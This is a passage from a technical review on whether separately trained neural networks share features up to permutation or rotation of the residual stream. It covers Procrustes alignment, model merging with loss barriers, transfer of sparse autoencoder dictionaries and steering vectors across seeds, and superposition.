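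The model's output does not depend on its outliers being on single coordinates. *QuaRot* (2024) multiplies rotations into the weights of a trained model, which removes the outliers without changing the output. The large direction still exists in the rotated model, but it is spread across many coordinates.

Directions can also matter a great deal to the model without being fixed axes. In a 2026 post, Guda takes the output-weight vector of the token the model is about to predict and studies the rest of the stream relative to it. Unlike an outlier coordinate, this reference direction changes with the prediction. Scrambling the directions of greatest variance orthogonal to it changed the model's text after 1.17 tokens on average, compared with 22.86 tokens for a random set of directions.

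Suppose two seeds of the 1,280-coordinate model each have 60 outlier coordinates and we match all of them correctly. The other 1,220 coordinates could still differ by any rotation. Such a rotation has 1,220 × 1,219 / 2 = 743,590 free parameters, which is 91% of the 818,560 for a rotation of the whole stream.

A matching score could easily hide this. If only 20 coordinates are outliers, each 20 times the typical size, they make up 86% of the summed squares of the activations. A permutation that matched only those 20 would seem to account for most of the activity. Correlations would be less misleading because they ignore the constant part of an outlier, but the outliers would then help less in finding the match.

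Adam acts on every coordinate, so it might give the remaining 1,220 a weaker axis preference that kurtosis doesn't reveal. The rotation test is a better way to look for this preference because it compares all the coordinates with those of another network. Repeating the test on seeds trained entirely with SGD or Muon and a single-gain normalisation would be a useful control for the results of de Varda and colleagues. The symmetry argument predicts that matching these seeds' stream coordinates would work no better than matching randomly rotated ones, even if the seeds had learned exactly the same features.

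## Aligning weights with rotations as well as permutations

If training fixes only some coordinates of the residual stream, a method that merges two transformers should be able to rotate the stream as well as reorder its coordinates. The first attempts used only permutations and left large loss barriers between the two models.

### Permutations alone on BERT

In *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations*, Verma and Elbayad (2024) merged pairs of models drawn from five BERT language models that differed in their initial weights and the order of their training data. They correlated activations over 100,000 sentences from books and used the assignment step described earlier, finding a separate permutation for each feed-forward layer. For attention, they first found the best ordering of coordinates for every possible pair of heads, then used the scores of those orderings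 to decide which heads to pair.

Plain averaging gave a barrier of 4.95. Permuting the feed-forward neurons reduced it to 4.31, and permuting the heads as well reduced it to 3.71. Even after matching, the average correlation between paired units was no higher than 0.3 in any layer.

With neurons and heads left in place, applying a single permutation to the residual stream raised the barrier from 4.95 to between 7.34 and 7.58, depending on which layers' activations were used to find it. The order of coordinates in one seed is unrelated to the order in another, so leaving it unchanged is itself an arbitrary pairing, yet the best-correlated pairing gave a higher barrier. A separate permutation for every sublayer, which has far more freedom but no longer preserves the model's function, gave a barrier of 9.38.

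Permuting the stream sometimes works. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) reports that the barrier between two seeds of a 10-million-parameter model fell from 1.68 to 0.66 with permutations, and to 0.42 when coordinates could also change sign. One would expect this if Adam had given the stream preferred axes with arbitrary order and sign. However, the models trained for only 1,000 steps, and the comparison did not include a full rotation.

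### The best rotation in closed form

There are infinitely many rotations, but finding the best one is easier than it sounds. Let R_A be a table whose columns are vectors that network A's weights write to the stream or read from it, such as token embeddings. Let R_B hold the corresponding vectors of network B in the same order. Procrustes alignment looks for the orthogonal matrix O that minimises

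‖R_A − O R_B‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. Since O preserves length, expanding the square gives

‖R_A‖² + ‖R_B‖² − 2 tr(OᵀC),  with C = R_A R_Bᵀ

where tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on O, so the task is to maximise tr(OᵀC). Write the singular value decomposition of C as C = USVᵀ, with singular values s₁, s₂, … on the diagonal of S. The trace of a product doesn't change when its last factor moves to the front, so

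tr(OᵀUSVᵀ) = tr(S VᵀOᵀU) = s₁z₁₁ + s₂z₂₂ + …

where Z = VᵀOᵀU. As a product of orthogonal matrices, Z is orthogonal too, and no entry of an orthogonal matrix exceeds 1. The sum is therefore largest when every diagonal entry is 1, which makes Z the identity and gives

O = UVᵀ

This is the same operation that Muon applies to its momentum matrix.

Permutation matching maximises the same quantity, tr(PᵀC), but a permutation can only pick one entry of C from each row and column. In the tilted cat and car example, network A has the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and network B has (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Then

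C = [0.71 0.71; −0.71 0.71]

Both singular values are 1, so O equals C. O turns B's cat direction into (1, 0) and its car direction into (0, 1), so the remaining distance is zero. The best permutation leaves the order unchanged, so the squared distance is still 1.17.

The derivation assumes that the columns are already paired. Token embeddings meet this assumption because each column belongs to the same token in both models. The vectors of hidden neurons are paired only after the neurons have been matched, so the algorithm has to alternate between rotating the stream and permuting the neurons.

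Like permutation matching, a Procrustes fit returns an answer even for networks with nothing in common. How closely it can align unrelated vectors depends on how many there are. For two unrelated sets of random embeddings in 512 dimensions, the best rotation raises the overall cosine similarity from 0 to about 0.09 when each set has 50,257 vectors, and to about 0.75 when each has 512. Real embeddings also tend to have a few dominant directions, which a rotation can line up even if the models have nothing else in common.

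### Training the rotation on the loss

Theus and colleagues use one orthogonal matrix O for the whole residual stream, one permutation of the hidden neurons per feed-forward layer, and one matching of the heads per attention layer. They compare heads through the query-key and value-output products, which don't depend on the coordinates used inside the head. Their weight-matching method finds all these transformations without any data.

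They then train the transformations on the loss of the averaged network, using much the same technique as Ainsworth and colleagues used for permutations. Training starts from the weight-matching solution. For the stream, each step replaces an unrestricted matrix with the nearest orthogonal one, which is again UVᵀ from a singular value decomposition. Network A's share of the average varies randomly between 0.4 and 0.6.

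The weights of A and B stay frozen throughout. Theus and colleagues tested the method on vision transformers of width 256, with four seeds for each dataset, and on two small GPT-2 models of width 512 trained on books. The barriers on test data were:

| Method | Vision, CIFAR-10 | Vision, CIFAR-100 | Small GPT-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain averaging | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching, permutations | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
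| Weight matching, with rotation | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Trained, permutations only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Trained, with rotation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes. For GPT-2, a barrier of 0.41 means that perplexity at the worst point of the path is about 1.5 times the value expected from the endpoints, compared with 4.8 times for a barrier of 1.57.

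The barrier disappeared only in the vision models, and only when the method combined a rotation with training. Weight matching with an untrained rotation did no better overall than trained permutations. It was slightly better on CIFAR-10, worse on CIFAR-100 (with a standard error of 0.21) and level on GPT-2.

The rotation helps when everything else stays the same. Theus and colleagues ran weight matching on CIFAR-10 with either a rotation or a permutation of the stream. The barrier fell steadily with the rotation and settled after five rounds, while further rounds made no significant difference with the permutation.

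Theus and colleagues also found that training left the permutations of neurons and heads essentially as weight matching had set them, so nearly all the improvement came from O. To measure the change in O, they examined the extra rotation that leads from the weight-matching solution to the trained one. Any rotation can be split into turns within separate planes, and most of the turns in this one were smaller than 45 degrees. They call the adjustments minor, but if the angles were spread evenly up to 45 degrees, a typical vector would move by about 45% of its length, which is a substantial correction.

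The angles of the weight-matching rotation were spread almost uniformly around the circle. A random rotation would have angles like this, as expected if each seed orients its stream arbitrarily. But a random permutation with long cycles would too, so the angles can't show whether the two streams differ by a rotation or mainly by the order of their coordinates.

Another variant used *soft* permutations, which can map one neuron to a weighted mixture of several. This often improved the averaged network halfway along the path. However, a soft permutation changes what network B computes, so the path no longer ends at a network equivalent to B. A lower barrier in the middle can thus come from extra flexibility that weakens the correspondence the barrier was supposed to measure.

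### Rotations inside the attention heads

Zhang and colleagues apply the same closed-form solution to the coordinates inside each head. The queries and keys must share one rotation R, so they minimise the combined distance

‖R W_Q − W_Q′‖² + ‖R W_K − W_K′‖²

where the primes mark the second network, plus similar terms for the biases. Expanding both squares gives a single Procrustes problem with C = W_Q′W_Qᵀ + W_K′W_Kᵀ. Another rotation handles the values and the output matrix. The matching took between 1.6 and 3.5 seconds per pair of models, and it brought the weights of two vision transformers closer together than permutation-based methods did.

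The effect on the merged models was uneven:

| Models and test | Simple averaging | With matching |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RoBERTa, emotion classification | 35.87 | 35.87 |
| DeBERTa, emotion classification | 2.99 | 2.99 |
| RoBERTa, named entities | 60.88 | 60.88 |
| DeBERTa, named entities | 27.54 | 31.31 |
| DeBERTa, named entities, new dataset | 10.80 | 23.30 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | 7.60 | 10.22 |

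The language scores are F1 scores in percent, which combine precision and recall. The gain on the new dataset is large, but most of the others are small or zero. For the vision models, simple averaging with matching reached only 10% accuracy, the same as guessing. With the strongest merging method tested, which already aligns neurons, matching raised accuracy from 32.08% to 32.50%. The layers to match were chosen by validation performance, so even this gain may partly reflect that choice.

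The language results also provide little evidence about models trained from separate seeds. The RoBERTa models were all fine-tuned from one set of pre-trained weights, and the DeBERTa models from another, so the heads within each group were probably already close to aligned. The algorithm also pairs heads by their position in the layer, which is reasonable for models with a common starting point. But Verma and Elbayad found that strongly correlated heads in separately trained models often have different positions.

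Matching inside the heads can matter more when it is part of a larger search. Tran and colleagues criticise Theus and colleagues for leaving out transformations inside the heads, and an ablation in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) supports the criticism. Removing all of these transformations from Li and Shen's method raised the barrier from 0.82 to 1.48 for a vision transformer and from 0.18 to 0.37 for a language model with 160 million parameters.

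### Larger models

Li and Shen extended the approach to language models with up to 7 billion parameters. They keep the permutations from weight matching, since training them further did not change a single assignment, and train only the continuous transformations. Their main change is to transform both networks rather than moving B towards a fixed A. The barriers on ImageNet for the vision transformer, and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, for the Pythia language models, were:

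| Method | ViT-Base | Pythia-160M | Pythia-1B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain averaging | 6.57 | 6.28 | 4.60 |
| Weight matching | 6.50 | 6.04 | 4.75 |
| Method of Theus and colleagues | 2.00 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Li and Shen, one network transformed | 1.05 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Li and Shen, both networks transformed | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.23 |

Weight matching, which had removed most of the barrier in the small models of Theus and colleagues, hardly helped here and was slightly harmful for Pythia-1B. Almost all of the reduction came from training on the loss. The models in these pairs differ in more than their seeds. One Pythia model of each size was trained on the full text collection and the other on a version without duplicates, and only one of the vision transformers had been pre-trained on a larger image collection. At the largest sizes, the barrier was 0.18 for Pythia-6.9B but 1.53 for a pair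 of OLMo models with 7 billion parameters.

Li and Shen prove that transforming both networks gives no more freedom than transforming one. If G_A rotates A's stream and G_B rotates B's, the average computes the same function as if A had stayed fixed and B had been rotated by the relative rotation between G_A and G_B. Yet for Pythia-1B, the barrier was 0.23 with both networks transformed and 0.28 with only one, because the optimiser found better solutions when it could transform both. The size of a remaining barrier therefore depends on how well the optimiser searches as well as on the networks.

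A low barrier can be misleading too. Li and Shen trained the transformations on WikiText and measured the barrier on other WikiText articles. The two original Pythia-1B models had perplexities of 17.69 and 17.64. Perplexity fell to 12.99 one tenth of the way along the path, well below both, then rose to 22.25 in the middle. If the alignment only undid a difference in coordinates, there would be no obvious reason for an averaged network to outperform both models. More likely, training adapted the averaged networks to WikiText by using a small amount of one model's weights to correct the other's. The original models can't benefit in this way because the transformations leave their functions unchanged.

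This affects the size of the barrier. The loss in the middle of the path is 0.23 higher than the average loss of the endpoints, but 0.54 higher than the lowest loss on the path. A fairer reference would be the loss of the original models after a similar amount of adaptation to WikiText.

The merged models also did much worse on tasks that played no part in the fitting:

| Pythia-1B, accuracy (%) | PIQA | SciQ | ARC-E |
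| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 70.95 | 83.90 | 56.73 |
| Plain averaging | 54.35 | 35.50 | 29.08 |
| Both networks transformed | 56.42 | 64.40 | 37.16 |

PIQA tests everyday physical reasoning with two possible answers, so guessing scores 50%. The other two tests contain science questions. Li and Shen acknowledge the losses and suggest that more training data might reduce them. They also interpret the low barriers as a sign that separate models converge on similar solutions even in their weights. The results on new tasks only modestly support this interpretation, because the alignment preserved much less of the models' abilities than would be expected from a barrier of 0.23.

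### True correspondence or flexible fitting

A rotation of a 512-dimensional stream has 512 × 511 / 2 = 130,816 free parameters. Theus and colleagues adjust all of them to reduce the loss of the averaged network, then report that this loss is low. The barrier may therefore have fallen because the fit was flexible enough to lower it, rather than because the rotation found directions with the same meaning in both networks.

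A sceptic can object that the objective rewards any rotation that makes averaging less harmful. The rotation might line up shared features, or it might turn B's directions away from A's so that the two interfere less, as reciprocal orthogonality does with permutations. This objection doesn't depend on overfitting in the usual sense, so it still applies even though the barriers are measured on test data and the rotation's 130,816 free parameters are well under 1% of the weights in the small GPT-2. Geometry alone is also not enough to distinguish a match of features from a coincidence. If A represents cat and car along two perpendicular directions and B represents dog and bird along two other perpendicular directions, some rotation will line up the directions perfectly.

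Two results count against the idea that almost any rotation could be tuned to work. Weight matching finds its rotation without using the loss, yet that rotation and the permutations together removed 79% of the barrier on CIFAR-10 and 64% on GPT-2. The starting point also mattered more than it should if almost any rotation would do. When Theus and colleagues began training from the weight-matching solution, the barrier on CIFAR-10 reached zero within one or two passes through the data. When they began from the identity, with the same free parameters, a barrier remained after 15 passes. However, the optimiser may have got stuck, and Li and Shen's comparison shows how sensitive these searches are. The first result is also weaker evidence at larger sizes, where weight matching barely reduced the barrier.

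Several controls could separate the two explanations. The most basic is to run the procedure on networks that should share few features, such as one trained on photographs and another on sound spectrograms, and test each on its own task. Any improvement over plain averaging would then serve as a baseline for how much flexible fitting helps when few features are shared. A positive control would apply a known random rotation to a copy of a model, add noise to its weights, and check whether the method recovers the rotation.

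Repeating the fit would also help. If two networks share a geometry, fits on different halves of the data should give nearly the same O, at least in the directions that carry activity. With three seeds, rotating from C to B and then from B to A should match the direct rotation from C to A. Ito and colleagues found a similar consistency for permutations from weight matching, but much less for permutations trained on the loss. Comparing rotations in the same way would show how much of the training step's improvement is specific to one pair of networks.

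The most direct control is to test whether a rotation correctly matches items that were not used to fit it. A map can fit more closely yet match less accurately, as *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) shows. The study aligned the activations of language models trained on different languages, then used each mapped vector to search for its counterpart in the other language. The correct counterpart ranked first 0.2% of the time without alignment and 88.7% of the time with a Procrustes rotation. More flexible maps, which could also stretch the space, had lower errors (0.439 and 0.456, against 0.689 for the rotation) but found the correct counterpart less often.

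Token embeddings allow the same test on weights. One could leave 5,000 tokens out of the Procrustes fit, rotate their embeddings from network B, and count how often each lands closest to the same token's embedding in network A. Guessing would be right one time in 5,000. One could then train O on the loss, leaving the same tokens out of the training text, and repeat the test to see whether training had improved the correspondence or only the averaged network. If the barrier fell while retrieval got worse, the further drop would have come from flexible fitting.

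## Moving feature dictionaries between runs by rotating activations

Feature dictionaries can also help test whether the residual streams of two seeds differ only by a rotation. If they do, an SAE trained on one seed should work on the other's activations after the right rotation. In the single-author preprint *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) ran this test on two kinds of transformer and concluded that separate runs learn the same features up to a rotation.

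### One dictionary for two seeds

The smaller model is a toy transformer with 104,448 parameters. It reads strings made of three kinds of brackets and tracks how deeply the brackets are nested and whether the string is valid. McCann trained five copies that shared frozen input and output weights, and five more that shared no weights. The larger models are nine independently trained seeds of Pythia-70m.

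The test has three steps:

1. Train an SAE on seed A's activations at one place in the network.
2. Run seeds A and B on the same inputs and use Procrustes alignment to find the orthogonal matrix R that brings B's centred activations closest to A's.
3. Apply A's SAE to B's activations, with and without R, and compute the explained variance (EV).

| Models | Coordinates in the stream | EV without rotation | EV after rotation |
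| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toy, shared input and output weights | 64 | Negative at all internal sites | 0.976 to 0.990 |
| Toy, independent | 64 | −1.53 to −0.58 | 0.965 to 0.987 |
| Pythia-70m | 512 | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 |

On Pythia, the average EV without rotation was negative at every site from the third block onward.

A rotation alone can make the EV negative, even when two networks store the same features. Suppose cat and car are each present half the time, independently and with strength 1. Network A stores them as (cat, car), and its SAE has one latent for each. Network B is A rotated by 180 degrees, so it stores (−cat, −car). When A's SAE is applied to B's activations, its encoder receives only zeros and negative numbers, so ReLU keeps both latents at zero and the reconstruction is always (0, 0). The mean squared error is 1 and the total variance is 0.5, so the EV is 1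 − 1/0.5 = −1. Rotating B's activations back makes the reconstruction perfect.

### Why a restored EV is weak evidence

A high EV doesn't show that the SAE has found its own features in the other network. McCann also gave the toy's SAEs random Gaussian vectors with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. These vectors preserve how much activity lies along each direction, but they contain no features such as cats, cars or brackets. The SAEs still reconstructed them with an EV between 0.94 and 0.98.

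An SAE can reconstruct vectors without detecting any features in them because it has so many latents. With two latents per coordinate, one for positive values and one for negative values, it could reconstruct any vector exactly, since ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x. The toy's 64 coordinates would need 128 such latents, and the SAE has 512. The sparsity penalty discourages this solution, but a dictionary that partly resembles it will still reconstruct noise well.

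R therefore only has to line up the directions with the most variance to restore most of the EV. But the rotated activations left less variance unexplained than the noise did (1.0% to 2.4%, against 2% to 6%), so R may have matched more than those directions. McCann reports no noise baseline for Pythia, where the EV after rotation was as low as 0.85.

At best, the recovery is evidence that the two networks have the kind of similarity that weight matching finds in image classifiers. A rotation can also align the dominant directions of unrelated networks, so a useful control would be to fit R after pairing A's activations on each input with B's activations on a different input.

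McCann describes no held-out data for the rotation, but this is probably a minor problem. The rotation has 130,816 free parameters, while the 65,536 tokens used for the Pythia SAEs provide more than 33 million activation values. If R was fitted to all of them, the same fitting procedure could align two unrelated sets of random vectors to a cosine similarity of only about 0.08. The true figure could be higher because tokens from the same text are not independent. Scoring R on new text would be an easy check, but it would not solve the problem with the noise, because that problem concerns what EV measures.

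### Whether the same latents respond

A better test is whether a latent responds to the same inputs in both networks. McCann passed both seeds' activations through A's SAE and correlated each latent's activation in A with its activation in B. Gaussian noise would fail this test because it has no relation to the inputs.

On Pythia, rotating the activations raised the average correlation at each site from 0.01–0.08 to 0.25–0.44. The share of latents with a correlation above 0.5 rose from at most 8% to 15–51%. On the toy model with shared weights, rotation raised the average correlation from 0.03–0.51 to 0.27–0.74.

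These are real improvements, but the remaining difference on Pythia is larger than McCann's description of it as "a small residual" suggests. At a correlation of 0.44, one latent's activation predicts 19% of the variance of the other's, and at 0.25 it predicts 6%. At most sites on Pythia, most latents may respond too differently to the same inputs to get the same label in both networks.

Differences between separately trained dictionaries can't explain the low correlations, because both seeds used the same SAE. Errors in R might partly explain them. A latent outputs zero below its threshold, so a small error in the activations can switch it on or off. One could measure this effect by adding errors of the same size to A's own activations and checking how much the correlations fall.

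The toy model provides further evidence that separate runs are not simply rotated copies of each other. McCann took networks trained from different seeds but with shared input and output weights, aligned their weights using permutations and rotations, then removed each of ten components separately. The effects of removing matching components from two networks correlated at only 0.52 to 0.69, whereas they would be identical if one network were a rotated copy of the other. The two networks' streams can be similar after rotation even if the networks divide the work between their components differently.

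### Decoder directions that match too well

McCann also compared separately trained dictionaries without rotating them. On Pythia, at least 99% of the latents at intermediate layers matched a latent in the other seed's SAE with a decoder cosine above 0.5, and the best cosine averaged between 0.91 and 0.93. At the toy's later sites, at least 98% of latents had a match above 0.5. McCann argues that the decoders agree while the encoder "reads from a rotated frame".

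Rotating the residual stream affects both the encoder and the decoder of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). If run B's activations are R⁻¹ times run A's, then B's decoder directions are also R⁻¹ times A's. The cosine similarities between matching decoder directions should therefore be low before B's directions are rotated by R and high afterward.

Each latent had 4,096 candidates, and the best of that many random directions in 512 dimensions would typically reach a cosine of about 0.16. If R were a random rotation, almost no latents would pass the threshold of 0.5, let alone 99% of them.

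The decoders may match because the SAEs started from the same random directions. If training moved those directions only slightly, the decoders would match regardless of what the two networks had learned. The match is unusual, since Paulo and Belrose found that only 30% of latents recurred between SAE seeds on a *single* network, and in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) only 20% of decoder columns could each be fitted by a single target vector from another seed. Repeating McCann's comparison with a different random start for each SAE would test this explanation.

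McCann is right that decoder cosines are not enough to establish shared features. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends also reporting how many matched pairs pass a test of their effect on the network's output.

### A random rotation or a random permutation

McCann makes a stronger claim about R itself: that it is statistically indistinguishable from a rotation drawn uniformly at random. The first piece of evidence is its distance from the identity matrix I, which for any orthogonal matrix is

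‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 tr(R)

The distance therefore depends only on the trace. A random rotation has a trace of about 0, give or take 1, so its distance is close to √(2d), which is 32.00 for Pythia. McCann measured an average of 31.99. But a random permutation would give almost the same distance, typically about √1022, or 31.97, because the trace of a permutation matrix is the number of coordinates it leaves in place, which is one on average. Some of McCann's matrices were slightly further than 32 from the identity, which is impossible for an exact permutation, but small fitting errors or a few sign flips would be enough to cause this.

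The second piece of evidence is the angles of R's eigenvalues, which for a random rotation are spread almost evenly around the circle. McCann compared R's angles with those of simulated random rotations using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, whose statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For individual matrices, the gap was between 0.0068 and 0.0104, with p-values of about 1.

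A random permutation would pass this test too. Any permutation consists of cycles, and a cycle of length L has eigenvalues at L evenly spaced angles. A random permutation of 512 coordinates has about seven cycles on average. Each cycle can put the cumulative count off by at most one eigenvalue, so with seven cycles the gap from an even spread is at most 7/512, or 0.014. With 512 eigenvalues in each matrix and 5,120 simulated ones, a p-value below 0.05 would require a gap of about 0.06. *The distribution of eigenvalues of randomized permutation matrices* (2010) mentions an earlier suggestion that finer statistics are needed to see how permutation matrices fit in with other random matrices.

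The eigenvalues of a random rotation repel one another, so they are spread much more evenly than independent values would be. The test assumes independent values, for which a gap of about 0.04 would be typical, so the p-values of about 1 don't indicate an especially good fit either.

A perfectly random rotation R would not show that the networks share features, because a Procrustes fit between two unrelated sets of activations would also look random.

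Distance from the identity is more informative within one training run, where coordinates keep the same positions. Between steps 3,000 and 143,000 of one Pythia seed, the rotation R was 16.81 from the identity at the one layer tested, which means its average diagonal entry was 0.72. The SAE trained at one checkpoint had an EV of −0.86 at the other without rotation and 0.73 with it. Almost all rotations in 512 dimensions have a distance from the identity within a few hundredths of 32, so this one is far closer than a random rotation would be, although McCann equates its distance with about half of the volume of all rotations.

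### The distance to the nearest permutation

Comparing R with the permutation closest to it does separate the two possibilities. For a permutation matrix P,

‖R − P‖² = 2d − 2 × (the sum of the entries of R that P selects)

If R were a permutation, its distance to the nearest permutation would be 0. McCann reports 29.6 ± 0.03, so a permutation alone can't describe the relation between these streams. McCann also attributes the whole gap between 29.6 and 32 to searching for the best match in a random matrix, but reports no simulated value for comparison.

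A rough calculation gives a slightly larger distance than the reported value. Even if a permutation could select the largest entry in every row of a random rotation, which is about 0.135 on average, the distance would be √(1024 − 2 × 512 × 0.135), or about 29.8. A permutation can also select only one entry per column, which raises the distance to roughly 29.9. The reported value corresponds to an average selected entry of 0.144, which is too high for a random rotation.

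The computation may explain this. If the search ignored signs and allowed several rows to be matched to the same column, a random rotation would give an average entry of 0.144 and a distance of 29.6, exactly as reported. R would then look random, but 29.6 would not be its distance to a permutation.

Alternatively, a few coordinates may really correspond. If about eleven entries of R were close to 1 and the rest were random, the distance would also fall to 29.6. Eleven coordinates would be 2% of the stream, within the range that Elhage and colleagues found for outlier coordinates. McCann has published the code, and running it on simulated random rotations would help decide between these explanations.

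Either answer is compatible with favoured coordinates. EleutherAI trained Pythia with Adam, so it probably has some outliers. A strictly random R would spread each seed's outlier directions over all the coordinates of the other seed. But a few matched coordinates would barely change the trace or the eigenvalue angles, and centring the activations removes the constant part of any outlier before the fit. The results therefore suggest that most of the stream's coordinates do not match between seeds, but they don't rule out a few that do.

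### Affine maps between models of different sizes

A square rotation can't connect streams of different widths. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, use affine maps, which can also stretch and shift activations. For a small model A and a larger model B from the same family, they train one map in each direction:

h_B ≈ T↑h_A + t↑,  h_A ≈ T↓h_B + t↓

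Training minimises the squared error of both maps, plus a penalty for failing to undo each other. To use A's SAE on B, the method maps B's activation down with T↓, applies the SAE, and maps the reconstruction back up with T↑. These steps combine into a new SAE for B. If A's encoder is ReLU(Mh + b), the new encoder matrix is MT↓, and each decoder direction f becomes T↑f.

The encoder and decoder use different maps because a decoder direction is added to the stream, whereas an encoder row turns the stream into a number. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) makes the same distinction between steering vectors and probes, which are linear detectors for a property. If the map is orthogonal, the two rules give the same vector, so McCann needs only one matrix.

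The transferred SAEs worked much less well than the originals:

| Model pair | EV in A | EV in B | Added loss in A | Added loss in B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-70M to 160M | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 2.16 |
| GPT-2 small to medium | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 2 2B to 9B | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.85 |

The added loss is the increase in the language model's loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activation. It is useful alongside EV because it gives weight to directions the model uses, even those with little variance.

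Chen and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the smaller width of A, since the transferred SAE can write to only as many dimensions as A's stream has. The lower EV therefore doesn't contradict McCann's results for models of equal size. McCann claims that the best map between seeds is orthogonal "not merely affine", but the experiments fitted only orthogonal maps. Fitting orthogonal and affine maps on one half of the data and comparing their errors on the other half would test the claim.

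The transferred SAEs also made good starting points for training new ones. Training from the transferred SAE to an EV of about 0.9 on Pythia-160M took 30% to 50% less computation than training from scratch, counting the computation used to fit the maps. Chen and colleagues attribute the reduction to features the models share, which the new SAE doesn't have to relearn. A dictionary that merely covered B's high-variance directions might also shorten training, so a starting point with the same covariance but scrambled features would be a helpful control.

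They also looked at which latents kept their role. They had another language model rewrite sentences to keep the structure but change the content, for example by replacing a list of fruit with a list of animals. They called a latent structural if it was active in every version, as a detector for the last comma in a list would be, and semantic otherwise. They then correlated each latent's estimated contribution to the next-token prediction before and after transfer. In GPT-2, structural latents transferred fairly consistently, while semantic ones tended to transfer either well or badly, a split that an average over all latents would not show.

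### Steering vectors

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the residual stream to change a model's behaviour. McCann computed steering vectors as the difference between the average activations for two kinds of input, then applied them to other seeds without rotating them. On the toy model with shared input and output weights, the vector for nesting depth worked almost equally well in other seeds. The vector for invalid strings needed about four times the strength. A third vector, for closing brackets, had no effect in its own seed at low strength but reduced accuracy in the others by 18 percentage points.

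McCann tested Pythia vectors for sentiment, names and the size of numbers. The vectors changed the output 1.8 to 10 times as much in models trained from other seeds as in their own. McCann calls this "inverted" transfer, but the measure used, Kullback–Leibler divergence, shows only how much the output changed, not whether the effect reversed. An arbitrary vector of the same length might change the output just as much.

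These results show that unrotated vectors are unreliable, but they would also be unreliable if the seeds had learned different features. According to the preprint's abstract, a Procrustes fit transfers steering vectors, but the experiments don't include rotated vectors. McCann's accompanying post, *Features of SAEs are universal*, predicts an improvement from rotating them.

Other researchers have used Procrustes alignment to move steering vectors between different models, but not between seeds. *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) translated vectors from a Gemma model to several layers of a Llama model. Procrustes was the best translation method at every layer, and its steering success score was on average 5.6 points below that of vectors computed in Llama itself. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) uses a stricter design, fitting the rotation on one set of concepts and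 steering with others. It also compares the result with a random direction and with a rotation fitted to wrongly paired concepts. The same controls would suit McCann's nine Pythia seeds.

With affine maps, *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) steered Gemma 2 9B using SAE features from the 2B model, and found that mapping the feature strengths worked better than mapping the activations themselves. Chen and colleagues tried to make the 9B model answer in another language. They compared a vector computed in the 9B model with one transferred from the 2B model, and counted the answers in the intended language:

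| Language | 2B model, own vector | 9B model, own vector | 9B model, vector from 2B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German | 81% | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 74% | 80% | 69% |
| French | 83% | 9% | 69% |
| Swedish | 69% | 79% | 31% |
| Czech | 42% | 55% | 0% |
| Greek | 85% | 87% | 4% |

The French result shows that a transferred vector can work better than the model's own. Transfer worked better for languages that were more common in the web text Chen and colleagues used to train the maps. Errors along rarely active directions add little to the squared error, so training does little to correct them. Both models have a direction that reliably produces Greek, but the map fails to connect them, so a failed transfer is not evidence that the second model lacks the feature.

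## Why superposition defeats both permutations and rotations

The transferred Greek vector may have failed only because the map needed more Greek text. With superposition, a linear map can fail in a way that more text would not fix, because two networks may represent exactly the same features but overlap them differently. In that case, no permutation or rotation turns one network's activations into the other's.

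### Five features in two neurons

Suppose that exactly one of the five features in Elhage and colleagues' pentagon is active on each input, each equally often and always at strength 1. Network A stores feature k at an angle of 72k degrees, so when that feature is active, the network's two neurons have activations cos(72k°) and sin(72k°). These neurons have no activation function, so their values can be negative.

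If network B has the same pentagon with its two axes swapped, each neuron in A has an exact partner in B, and the best permutation gives an average correlation of 1. If B's pentagon is instead rotated by 45 degrees, B's neurons are equal mixtures of A's. The best permutation then gives only 0.71, as it did for the tilted cat and car, but Procrustes alignment recovers the rotation and gives 1.

Now let B store feature k at 144k degrees. This is the second pentagon from the introduction, apart from a reflection:

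| Active feature | Activations in A | Activations in B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (0.31, 0.95) | (−0.81, 0.59) |
| 2 | (−0.81, 0.59) | (0.31, −0.95) |
| 3 | (−0.81, −0.59) | (0.31, 0.95) |
| 4 | (0.31, −0.95) | (−0.81, −0.59) |
| 5 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

Every neuron's activation averages zero over the five inputs, so two neurons have zero correlation if the products of their activations sum to 0. For the first neuron of each network, the products are −0.25 four times and 1 once, which sum to 0. The products for the other three pairs of neurons also sum to 0, so both possible permutations score 0.

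A rotation does no better. Procrustes alignment maximises tr(OᵀC), where C contains these same sums of products. Since C is all zeros, every rotation gives 0, and the squared distance between the two sets of activations stays at 10. Linear regression, which may also stretch the space, can't predict anything about B's neurons from A's. (Linear CKA is 0 too, and Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, prove that it generally depends on how features overlap.)

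The angles between the same features differ in the two pentagons (see the introduction), so a rotation can align at most one of the five features with its counterpart.

Yet neither network lacks anything that the other has. If A's activations are (a₁, a₂), then B's are

(a₁² − a₂², 2a₁a₂)

because squaring in this way doubles the angle. The relation between the networks is exact but not linear.

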